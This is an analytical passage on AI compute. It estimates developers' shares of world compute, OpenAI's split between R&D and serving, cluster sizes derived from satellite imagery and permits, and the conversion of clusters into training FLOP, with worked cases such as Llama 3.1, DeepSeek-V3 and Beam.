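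The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of a world total of 16 million. If installation took longer and the total was only 12 million, the same sum would be 51% of it, but Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running, which lowers the share to about 47%. So the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its regular data. It does not break down the rest of the compute, but says it was likely used by smaller language model developers, by companies that run openly available models, and for AI in video, biology, robotics and recommendations.

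OpenAI's share rose in 2025 because its computing power roughly quadrupled while the world stock tripled. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Both companies were therefore using much more compute by late 2026 than the end-2025 figures show.

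### Serving, experiments and final runs

OpenAI has not published how it divides its compute between serving users, experiments and final training runs, so the figures come from press reports and leaked documents.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cloud compute | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | Press reports; the last quarter of 2024 is a projection |
| R&D compute | About $5 billion | About $8 billion | Epoch AI's estimates from press reports |
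| Serving users | $1.8 billion | About $8 billion | Press report for 2024; remainder for 2025 |
| All R&D expenses, including staff | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | Leaked accounts |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion | Leaked accounts |

For 2024, Epoch AI started from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubles the research figure to $2 billion and makes R&D about 74% of the total. For 2025, Epoch AI first used a projection of about $9 billion for R&D compute, then later estimated about $8 billion, which is half of that year's spending.

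The leaked accounts could also support a different split. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* published the 2024 figures from audited documents that, by its account, the *Financial Times* verified. TechSpot, which gives the R&D totals for both years, reports that $10.59 billion of the 2025 R&D total went to Microsoft. If nearly all of that paid for computing, R&D took about 65% of OpenAI's reported cloud spending. But Where's Your Ed At also reported that OpenAI spent $3.65 billion on serving its models through Microsoft in the third quarter of 2025 alone, almost half the cost of revenue for the whole year. That would put the R&D share well below 50%. The sources may count different things, and an even split is a reasonable middle estimate with a wide margin of error.

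Anthropic's listing documents provide a firmer comparison because the company is legally answerable for them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from them that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At least 66% of that went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. At most 27% went to serving paying customers, compared with up to 44% in the first half of 2025.

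Only a small part of R&D spending goes into the final training runs. OpenAI's largest run of 2024 was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The geometric midpoints give:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

That is 8% of the $5 billion. OpenAI's other models of the period, such as GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, were much smaller. They add roughly $60 million if we take Epoch AI's central estimates of their training compute and assume that H100s ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak. Final runs therefore took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. Even if every input to the GPT-4.5 estimate were at the top of its range, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

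Epoch AI found that final training runs also used a minority of R&D compute at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. In theory, companies that follow the leaders need fewer experiments and can put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to test it.

### From chips held to chips free for one run

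Using a tenth of a year's R&D spending to size a single run gives too low a figure, because a large run occupies many chips for only a few months. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a steady rate during 2024, it had about 200,000 H100e in the middle of the year. GPT-4.5, at 63,000 H100s, would have occupied about a third of the fleet while it trained, and over 40% of the part used for R&D. Meta's largest disclosed run used a smaller share. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its leading models in late 2024, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000, or about 13% of the 248,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Meta had for frontier AI at the end of 2024.

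The table applies this reasoning to OpenAI at the end of 2025. The first row is Epoch AI's estimate. The R&D range reflects the conflicting financial reports, and the share for one run is an assumption based on the two examples from OpenAI and Meta.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that OpenAI used (H100e) | 1.25 million | 1.74 million | 2.19 million |
| Share for R&D | 35% | 50% | 65% |
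| Compute for R&D (H100e) | 440,000 | 870,000 | 1.42 million |
| Share of R&D for one large run | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| **Compute free for that run (H100e)** | **66,000** | **260,000** | **710,000** |

The outer columns combine three low or three high values, which is unlikely. If the three errors are independent, the range narrows to about 110,000 to 480,000 H100e. The central value is 15% of OpenAI's compute and less than 2% of what was operating worldwide.

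A developer that gave two-thirds of its compute to R&D, as Anthropic did in early 2026, would have about 345,000 H100e for the run instead of 260,000. Running fewer or smaller experiments would also leave more compute for the run. A large new site helps too, because it provides many chips of one type at once, and the developer can train on them before assigning them to customers.

Customer demand, however, leaves fewer chips for a training run. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and told investors that customers want more than it can supply, so it visibly loses sales for every chip it reserves for a long run. If serving took 65% of OpenAI's compute, the run would get about 180,000 H100e. The developers' own staff are another growing group of users. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that by October 2026, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers used was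 doubling roughly every month. A training run also normally uses one type of chip, so a mixed fleet like Anthropic's, which includes chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, leaves even fewer for a single run.

A developer may also choose a smaller training run than its compute allows. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 even though its R&D compute spending had grown considerably. Epoch AI attributes this partly to market pressure, because a larger run would have delayed the release.

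## How to measure a single training cluster

The estimate above leaves OpenAI with about 260,000 H100e for one large run at the end of 2025. OpenAI could use them all on one run only if they were in a single cluster, or a few clusters with fast links between them. Outsiders can check this more directly than a company's internal budgets, because a large cluster fills buildings that satellites can photograph and that need local government permits.

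### From 25,000 chips to 1.5 million H100e

Between 2019 and early 2024, several of the best-known AI clusters had about 25,000 chips each. The Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had 27,648 of Nvidia's V100s in January 2019, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training run drew 19 megawatts, about what 25,000 A100s would need. In March 2024, Meta described two new clusters with 24,576 H100s each. The gain in computing power between these systems came from faster chips. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 is about eight times as fast as a V100.

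Colossus 1, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, had 100,000 H100s by September 2024. Since then, the record for the largest site has changed hands repeatedly. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates.

| Date | Largest known site | H100e | Owner of the chips | User at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | 80,000 | Google | Google |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 100,000 | xAI | xAI |
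| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | xAI | xAI |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 300,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | 490,000 | Meta | Meta |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | Meta | Meta |
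| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | 1.1 million | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI and others |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI and others |

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the records up to May 2026 and found growth of 3.3x a year, or a doubling every seven months. The fit has only about ten points, and Epoch AI expects a typical point to be off by up to a factor of 1.3 in capacity and three months in date. When it varied the data at random to reflect these errors, 90% of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year. Extending the trend to November 2026 gives 1.3 to 1.5 million H100e. This agrees with the latest record, but a single new site is a weak test of the trend.

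The record for electric power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024 by Epoch AI's count, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100e per megawatt of computing equipment in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had about 1,180 in November 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the computing power of leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to early 2025, and that more chips and faster chips contributed equally. That figure covers the ten largest systems in 16-bit arithmetic, so comparing it with growth in the record does not prove that growth has accelerated.

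Epoch AI's data cover the United States best, so they could miss a record-setting site elsewhere. The Chinese sites Epoch AI has found are far smaller. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

### Estimating a site from satellite images

Most of these estimates start from cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power they can use. It usually stands on the roof or beside the building, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that it is hard to hide.

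Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts use images to estimate a site's IT power, the electrical capacity of its computing equipment. They learn of a site from news, company announcements or permits, and confirm it by looking for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. Then they count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove using a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They divide the total by an overhead factor, which covers heat from power supplies and lighting, to get the IT power.

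An image of one of Google's buildings in Omaha, for example, shows seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. The formula gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Other documents help where images are ambiguous. Air-quality permits list the number and size of the backup diesel generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak power, although the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup. Meta's Prometheus consists of tents, rented space and ordinary data center buildings, and beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI combined land-use maps, gas turbine permits and images of cooling equipment to estimate its size. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources put each building's total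 power between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

According to product specifications, the cooling formula could be off by a factor of two in either direction, but its results have been between 77% and 118% of the reference values Epoch AI could find. Epoch AI tuned the formula on those same values, so the comparison overstates its accuracy. Epoch AI more cautiously puts 80% of its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

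Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the formula doesn't work for them.

Analysts also disagree about which sites are largest. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI found that New Carlisle was the first site to reach 1 gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. The reason is hard to trace because SemiAnalysis sells its model to clients and does not publish it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out.

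### From megawatts to chips

Once the IT power is known, the number of chips follows from the power that each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip's rated power × overhead for servers and networking)

The first part of Colossus 2 is a good example because SpaceX disclosed both the chips and the power when it filed to go public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists this part at 239 megawatts of IT power.

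1. A Blackwell GPU in a GB200 rack has a rated power of about 1,200 watts.
2. Processors, memory, switches and other computing equipment raise this by a factor of 1.74, to about 2,090 watts.
3. Dividing 239 megawatts by 2,090 watts gives about 114,000 GPUs.
4. At 2.53 H100e each, they amount to about 290,000 H100e.

SpaceX reported in its filing that the cluster has about 110,000 of these GPUs, or 278,000 H100e, so the calculation is 4% too high. This comparison tests only the overhead factor, because Epoch AI also derived the 239 megawatts from the filing, by adding 14% to the 210 megawatts SpaceX gave for the servers. If the power were estimated from images, the error could easily be ten times as large.

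Cooling and power conversion add to the total draw of the building. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* multiplies the rated power of the chips by 2.03 for other computing equipment, then by 1.10 (for 2025) for the building. Colossus 1, with 200,000 chips rated at 700 watts, would therefore need:

200,000 × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 megawatts

Dividing those 313 megawatts by 700 watts would give 447,000 chips, more than twice the true number. The building factor is also uncertain. Epoch AI now assumes a peak factor of 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for other owners. The factor peaks on hot days, when cooling needs more power.

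Average electricity use, by contrast, understates a site's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that average use is 60–80% of capacity because equipment is sometimes idle or under maintenance. A site that draws 200 megawatts on average may have the equipment to draw 250 to 330.

### What makes many chips one cluster

Chips can work on the same training run only if they exchange results quickly enough that they do not spend much of their time waiting. A large site is therefore not always a single cluster. Epoch AI groups buildings into one data center if they have the same owner or operator and are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, whether or not a network connects them.

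The fastest links are inside a server or rack. In a standard H100 server, Nvidia's NVLink connects eight chips and gives each 900 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. A GB200 rack connects 72 Blackwell GPUs at twice that speed. Distance and heat limit how far designers can extend these links. Copper cables carry such fast signals for only a few meters, so the chips have to sit close together, which concentrates their heat. A GB200 rack draws well over 100 kilowatts.

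An H100 typically connects to other racks through a network port of 400 gigabits per second. That is 100 gigabytes per second counting both directions, a ninth of what NVLink provides. Optical cables can cover a whole campus, but every switch has a limited number of ports, so a network for 100,000 chips needs several layers of switches, any of which can become congested. Because the chips normally finish each training step together, one congested or broken link can delay all of the chips.

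Developers divide the work to suit these links. Chips that share the arithmetic of a single layer must exchange results several times per layer, so developers keep them inside one server or rack. Separate racks can hold different layers and pass along only the results at the boundaries. The slowest links are good enough to connect large groups of chips that each hold a full copy of the model and work on different data, because the groups combine their proposed changes to the parameters only once per training step.

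### Training across several sites

Since the groups need to communicate only once per step, they do not have to be in the same place. Suppose two sites train one model with a trillion parameters, and after each step they swap a two-byte change for every parameter. Each site then sends 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. To finish in two seconds, they need a link of 8 terabits per second in each direction, which equals the combined capacity of the network ports on 20 H100s. Distance adds little to the transfer time, because light in an optical fiber covers 1,000 kilometers in about 5 milliseconds. The same delay would severely slow chips that share the arithmetic of a layer, because it would recur at every exchange.

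OpenAI and Google have both said that they trained leading models in several data centers at once. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said that training the model had required more compute than any one of its high-speed networks could offer. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes training on groups of 8,960 TPUs in multiple data centers, with the groups working on different data and combining their results.

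There is little reason to doubt these statements, but they do not give the distances between the data centers or the number of chips in each. In June 2026 Epoch AI still described training across several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below the frontier scale. Both accounts could be right if the data centers were close together, since Epoch AI would count neighboring buildings as one site. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) called Colossus 1 the largest "single-coherent cluster" in operation but treated Google as a special case because of its skill at training across data centers.

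A ranking of single sites can also understate how much computing power a company could use for one training run. Google has not had the largest single site since August 2024. But Epoch AI's June 2026 estimates put the total capacity of its sites in Omaha, Papillion, Council Bluffs and Lincoln, all in the same part of Nebraska and Iowa, at about 510,000 H100e. That was two-thirds of the capacity of Prometheus, the largest single site a few weeks earlier. If Google can link its sites well enough, it can do a much larger run than its largest site could support alone.

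### Announced, installed and working capacity

A site's reported size may refer to the capacity its owner has promised, the electricity available, the equipment installed, or the equipment running. For Colossus 2, these figures differed several-fold in the first half of 2026. Elon Musk announced that it had reached 1 gigawatt, but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI's satellite image showed cooling for only 350 megawatts. *Colossus 1 & 2*, by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, gives the generating capacity that SpaceXAI had built for the site, and the figures for working equipment come from Epoch AI.

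| Colossus 2 in 2026 | Power |
|---|---|
| Musk's announcement, early in the year | 1,000 megawatts |
| Cooling in place at that time | 350 megawatts |
| Working computing equipment, January | 239 megawatts |
| Working computing equipment, April | 490 megawatts |
| Generating capacity, about May | 1,300 megawatts |
| Working computing equipment, mid-June | 946 megawatts |

The announced figure was 550,000 Blackwell chips, five times the 110,000 that Epoch AI thinks were running in January. At a doubling time of seven months, a fivefold error equals 16 months of growth. The site did come close to a gigawatt about five months later, so the announcement reflected the plan fairly well, but it greatly overstated what xAI could train on that winter.

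Even running chips can go offline for a while. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lowers its estimate for that site from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e in the autumn of 2025, when satellite images showed that the owner was replacing cooling equipment and had not yet connected a third substation. The estimate returned to 276,000 in November.

Opening dates are just as vague, since sites start up in stages. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from Measured AI, says Colossus 1 came online with 100,000 H100s in July 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it had only 25,000 in mid-August and 100,000 at the start of September. When a site grows this fast, a forecaster needs its capacity at several dates to know what a run lasting several months could use.

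Estimates of a site also go out of date. In November 2026, some of Epoch AI's pages still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and 1.1 million H100e, while others had been updated to 1,246 megawatts and 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* used the lower power figure and ranked New Carlisle first at 1,037 megawatts, but the higher figure puts Colossus 2 ahead.

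Slow construction gives outsiders some warning. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the sites on Epoch AI's map. SpaceXAI has been faster. It had the first 278,000 H100e of Colossus 2 running less than eight months after it began clearing land, and reached 946 megawatts after fifteen and a half months. It built Colossus 1 in an existing factory in 122 days.

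### One site, several uses

A working site may still run many jobs at once. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned system had about ten times the computing speed that the largest training run needed. Some of that gap comes from the method. The paper rates systems at their fastest number format, though many runs used a slower one, and it compares the largest system with the largest run even if they belonged to different companies. Correcting for the format could halve the gap, but it would still be large.

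Power estimates for individual runs allow a more direct comparison between a run and its cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth run drew 43 megawatts. Meta disclosed 32,000 H100s for the run, which works out to about 1,340 watts per chip. At that rate, the estimated 22 megawatts for Llama 3.1 405B would power about 16,000 H100s, or two-thirds of one of Meta's two clusters, and the estimated 110 megawatts for Grok 3 would power about 82,000. xAI's Colossus 1 had 100,000 chips in the autumn of 2024 and 200,000 when Grok 3 was released in February 2025, so the run would have used most of the site at first and less than half of it by the release.

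A site's use can also change completely. xAI built Colossus 1 mainly to train Grok, according to Wikipedia's *Colossus (supercomputer)*. In May 2026, Anthropic rented more than 300 megawatts of capacity there, with over 220,000 GPUs (Quartz, 2026). xAI's announcement, quoted in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAI's First Memphis Data Center*, says Anthropic will use the site to "directly improve" its capacity, so much of it probably went to serving customers. A forecaster who still counted the site toward the next Grok model would have overcounted by 276,000 H100e.

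The switch can also distort historical data. Epoch AI's table of record sites lists each site's current user for every past date, so Anthropic appears as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, twenty months before the agreement. Anyone matching sites to models has to check who was using the site during the training run.

With these cautions, site data provide a check on the estimate for OpenAI. At the end of 2025, its Abilene site had about 250,000 H100e, and Fairwater Atlanta, which it shared with Microsoft, had 370,000. Either could have held a run close to the central estimate of 260,000 if OpenAI had access to most of the chips. The high estimate of 710,000 exceeded the capacity of every known site at that time, so OpenAI would have had to spread a run of that size across several sites.

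## How to convert a cluster into the compute of one training run

The training compute that a cluster can deliver is the product of four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Suppose 100,000 H100s train a model for 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and 100 days are 8.64 million seconds, so the result is:

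100,000 × 9.89e14 × 0.40 × 8.64e6 ≈ 3.4e26 FLOP

This is 17 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Under the same assumptions, the 260,000 H100e that OpenAI could have used for one run at the end of 2025 would have performed 8.9e26 FLOP. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Training compute |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4e26 |
| 80,000 chips on average instead of 100,000 | 2.7e26 |
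| 8-bit peak speed, still at 40% | 6.8e26 |
| Utilization of 20% | 1.7e26 |
| Utilization of 50% | 4.3e26 |
| 23% of the time lost to failures and other interruptions | 2.6e26 |
| 60 days | 2.1e26 |
| 150 days | 5.1e26 |

A 60-day run at 20% utilization with 23% of the time lost comes to 8e25 FLOP, while a 150-day run at 50% utilization with no time lost comes to 6.4e26 FLOP. An estimate could therefore be wrong by several times even if it uses the exact number of chips and the correct number format.

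### Number format

The peak speed in the formula depends on which number format the developer used. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how it fills gaps in its model database, takes the format from the developer's paper if possible and otherwise guesses from the date and comparable models. For MedBERT, a medical model that its developers trained on a single chip for a week, the unreported format and chip settings could change the estimate fourfold.

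The utilization figure has to refer to the same number format as the peak speed. On an H100, 40% of the 16-bit peak is the same speed as 20% of the 8-bit peak, so multiplying the 8-bit peak by 40% doubles the result. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so two runs with equal totals may differ in precision.

### Utilization

Utilization should count only the arithmetic that training requires. Chips often repeat operations because storing every intermediate result would take too much memory, and some published figures include the repeats. *MLSYSIM* (2026) puts utilization for a run on 6,144 of Google's TPUs at 57.8% with the repeats and 46.2% without them. Using the higher figure in the formula would overstate that run's compute by a quarter.

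Chips fall short of their peak speed mainly because they wait for data from memory or other chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that utilization for Llama 3.1 405B was 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384, where each group of chips had less work per step. Utilization fell to 38% when Meta trained the model on much longer texts. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) cites a case in which communication between chips took 32% of training time.

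Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large runs at 30–50%, but several recent models fall below that range. Many of these are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. The chips have to pass tokens back and forth between experts, and each expert gets less work at a time. In the small training runs of *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), average utilization fell from 35.7% with one expert to 22.0% with 32.

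The AI developer Reflection trained Beam, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, on Nvidia's GB300 chips, which belong to the Blackwell generation. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives pretraining utilization as 21% at a steady pace and 18% on average. Even 18% of the chip's 16-bit peak is 405 trillion operations per second, about what Llama 3.1 405B got from an H100. A forecaster who assumed 40% for Beam, because Meta achieved that on H100s, would have overestimated the speed more than twofold.

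Utilization can also be low on older chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 21% in pretraining on A100s. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives about 49% on the same type of chip for LLaMA 65B, an earlier Meta model without a mixture-of-experts design. Epoch AI found that utilization rose by about 1.1x a year, but its data had utilization figures for only 22 models. The results for EngGPT2 and Beam are a good reason not to extend that trend.

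Low utilization can also be worth accepting. A mixture-of-experts model may need fewer operations to reach a given error, which can outweigh its slower arithmetic, but the trade-off can be close. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) tested two designs. The one with fewer active parameters reached a given error with fewer operations for much of the run, but the other got about 1.2 times as much computation out of the same hardware.

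### Failures and the length of the run

One broken chip can stop a whole run, because the chips work in sync. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta traced 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Over 90% of the time still went into useful training, because software handled all but three of the interruptions without major help from staff.

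Meta had lost much more time to failures with OPT-175B, an earlier model trained on 992 A100s. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports more than 40 interruptions in two weeks, with 56% of time lost to failures.

Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. At Meta's rate of unexpected interruptions per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would stop 47 times a day, or every half hour. If each stop wasted ten minutes, the cluster would lose a third of its time. To avoid that, developers need more reliable hardware, faster restarts, or software that lets the other chips keep working when one fails.

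Beam's pretraining lasted 21.9 days and had a goodput, or productive share of the run's duration, of 77%. The run restarted 103 times, and the median time from a restart to the first new step was 9.7 minutes. Reflection also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. After Reflection fixed a series of problems, goodput rose to 92.3% for the last fifth of the training steps.

After each restart, the chips also took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their usual speed. *Beam Model Technical Report* counts this slow period in the 18% average utilization, not in the goodput. Anyone using the steady 21% utilization would have to subtract the slow period separately.

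The length of the run is often the hardest number to find. A model's release date is a poor guide to when pretraining ended, since post-training and testing come in between. The cluster may also grow during the run, in which case the formula should use the average number of chips. Assumptions about length also go out of date, because runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time for the models with the most training compute grew by about 1.5x a year from 2018.

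### Counting operations from the size of the model

The second way to estimate training compute needs no information about hardware:

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 6 comes from how a neural network learns. In the forward pass, the network processes a token by multiplying each parameter by an input and adding the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter.

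The backward pass then calculates how to reduce the error. For each layer, it computes how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, a result used in the calculations for the preceding layer. Each of these two computations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. *MoRE* (2026) likewise counts two operations forward and four backward per parameter per token. Updating the parameters adds little arithmetic because it happens only once per large batch of tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, the batch size grew to 16 million tokens.

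For mixture-of-experts models, the formula uses only the active parameters, those used to process a given token. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, but in most layers it sends each token to only 8 of 256 experts, so 23.4 billion are active. Using the total would make the estimate 21 times too high.

Repeated data add to training compute each time the model trains on them. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion of them were unique. Using the size of the dataset as the number of training tokens would underestimate the run's compute by 42%.

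The formula leaves out attention, which compares each token with earlier ones, because most of that arithmetic involves no parameters. The omission is about 2% in Beam's pretraining. For Llama 3.1 405B, attention adds about 4% when sequences are 8,192 tokens long and about two-thirds when they are 131,072 tokens long, if each token can attend to all earlier ones. Meta trained on longer sequences for only about 800 billion tokens, roughly 5% of the total, so the formula still works well for the whole run.

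Epoch AI prefers counting operations when there is enough information, since the hardware formula usually requires a guess at utilization.

### Three documented cases

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish enough to compare the two methods. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Lockwood's *Llama 3.1* gives 15.6 trillion training tokens:

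6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

Meta's own figure for its training budget is also 3.8e25 operations. The 16,384 H100s, measured at 400 trillion operations per second each, together perform 6.6e18 per second. If 90% of the time was productive, they would have needed 75 days for the run and would have completed 72% of it in the 54 days for which Meta counted interruptions.

The two methods are therefore consistent, but this is a weak test because the 75 days come from the formula. The test could have failed only if the implied run had been shorter than the 54 days or implausibly long. The run also used fewer than 16,384 chips part of the time, which would have made it longer.

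Beam allows a better test because Reflection reports the duration. The operation count is 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3e24 FLOP. The hardware formula, with goodput as an extra factor, gives:

6,144 chips × 2.25e15 × 0.18 × 0.77 × 1.89 million seconds ≈ 3.6e24 FLOP

The results differ by 8%, and rounding in the utilization figure could explain part of the gap. An outsider who knew only the chips and the duration, and assumed 40% utilization with no lost time, would have estimated 1.0e25, about three times the true value.

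The third case is a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 has the H100's peak speed but slower links between chips. The operation count is 3.3e24 FLOP, the same as Beam's. Dividing it by the chip-hours gives 343 trillion operations per second per chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, and utilization against that peak is only 17%. An analyst who assumed 40% of the 8-bit peak would have overestimated the run's compute by a factor of 2.3.

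| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
| Operation count | 3.8e25 FLOP | 3.3e24 FLOP | 3.3e24 FLOP |
| Chips | Up to 16,384 H100s | 2,048 H800s | 6,144 GB300s |
| Pretraining chip-hours | About 29 million (calculated) | 2.7 million | 3.2 million |
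| Utilization, 16-bit peak | 38–43% | 35% (calculated) | 18% |

Beam took more chip-hours than DeepSeek-V3 for the same number of operations, even though Beam's chips have more than twice the 16-bit peak speed. Part of the difference may come from how the hours were counted. DeepSeek's total is exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 hours it reports per trillion tokens, so the total may leave out time lost to restarts.

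### Reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the data exist before the run begins. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate its own attempts at a task, which a program or another model then scores. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or 2 operations per active parameter. Training on that token takes another 6. If the developer trains once on every attempt, the total is:

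reinforcement learning compute = 8 × active parameters × generated tokens

Generation accounts for a quarter of this compute. If the developer discards half of the attempts, generation rises to 4 operations for every 6 used for training.

Generation takes up a much larger share of the chips than of the arithmetic. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips read many parameters from memory but do little arithmetic with them. Some tasks also involve waiting for other software, such as a program the model is testing. In Beam's reinforcement learning, the median attempt took about 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour.

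Reflection used between 3.9 and 5.4 chips to generate attempts for every chip it used for training. If it trained once on every attempt, the generating chips made up about 80% of the total but performed a quarter of the operations, and their utilization was less than a tenth of the training chips'.

This makes the usual hardware formula misleading. Beam's reinforcement learning occupied about 10,500 chips for four weeks, 2.2 times the chip-hours of pretraining. At 40% utilization, that would be 2.3e25 FLOP, or seven times the pretraining total. A more realistic estimate counts only the training chips at first and assumes they ran at 8–14% of their peak, the range Beam reached when training on longer texts after pretraining. Adding a third for generation gives 0.9e24 to 2.1e24 FLOP, or about 30–60% of pretraining.

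That would mean 50,000 to 110,000 tokens for each of the 100 million attempts, which is plausible for long programming tasks. The estimate is still rough, because utilization in reinforcement learning may have differed and Reflection discarded some attempts.

Analysts also have to decide whether to count only the training passes, add the compute for generating attempts, or also add the compute for the models that score them. It makes sense to include generation, since the run could not proceed without it. Epoch AI did this for AlphaGo Zero when it counted the simulated games. Scoring models belong in the total for the same reason, but developers rarely say how much compute these models use.

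Epoch AI's database has a separate column for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, so anyone comparing models has to check which training stages each figure covers. The choice of stages made little difference for DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, but it could change Beam's total by half.

### Training data from a larger model

Developers often use a large model, the teacher, to generate training data for a smaller one, the student. Generating each token takes 2 operations per active parameter of the teacher, and training on it takes 6 per active parameter of the student. Generating the data therefore takes more compute than training on it if the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student.

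If a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters generates 1 trillion tokens for a student model with 20 billion, generating the tokens takes 4e23 FLOP and training the student on them once takes 1.2e23. Generation takes even more compute if the developer keeps only the best of several answers. For part of Llama 3's post-training data, Meta typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and kept one.

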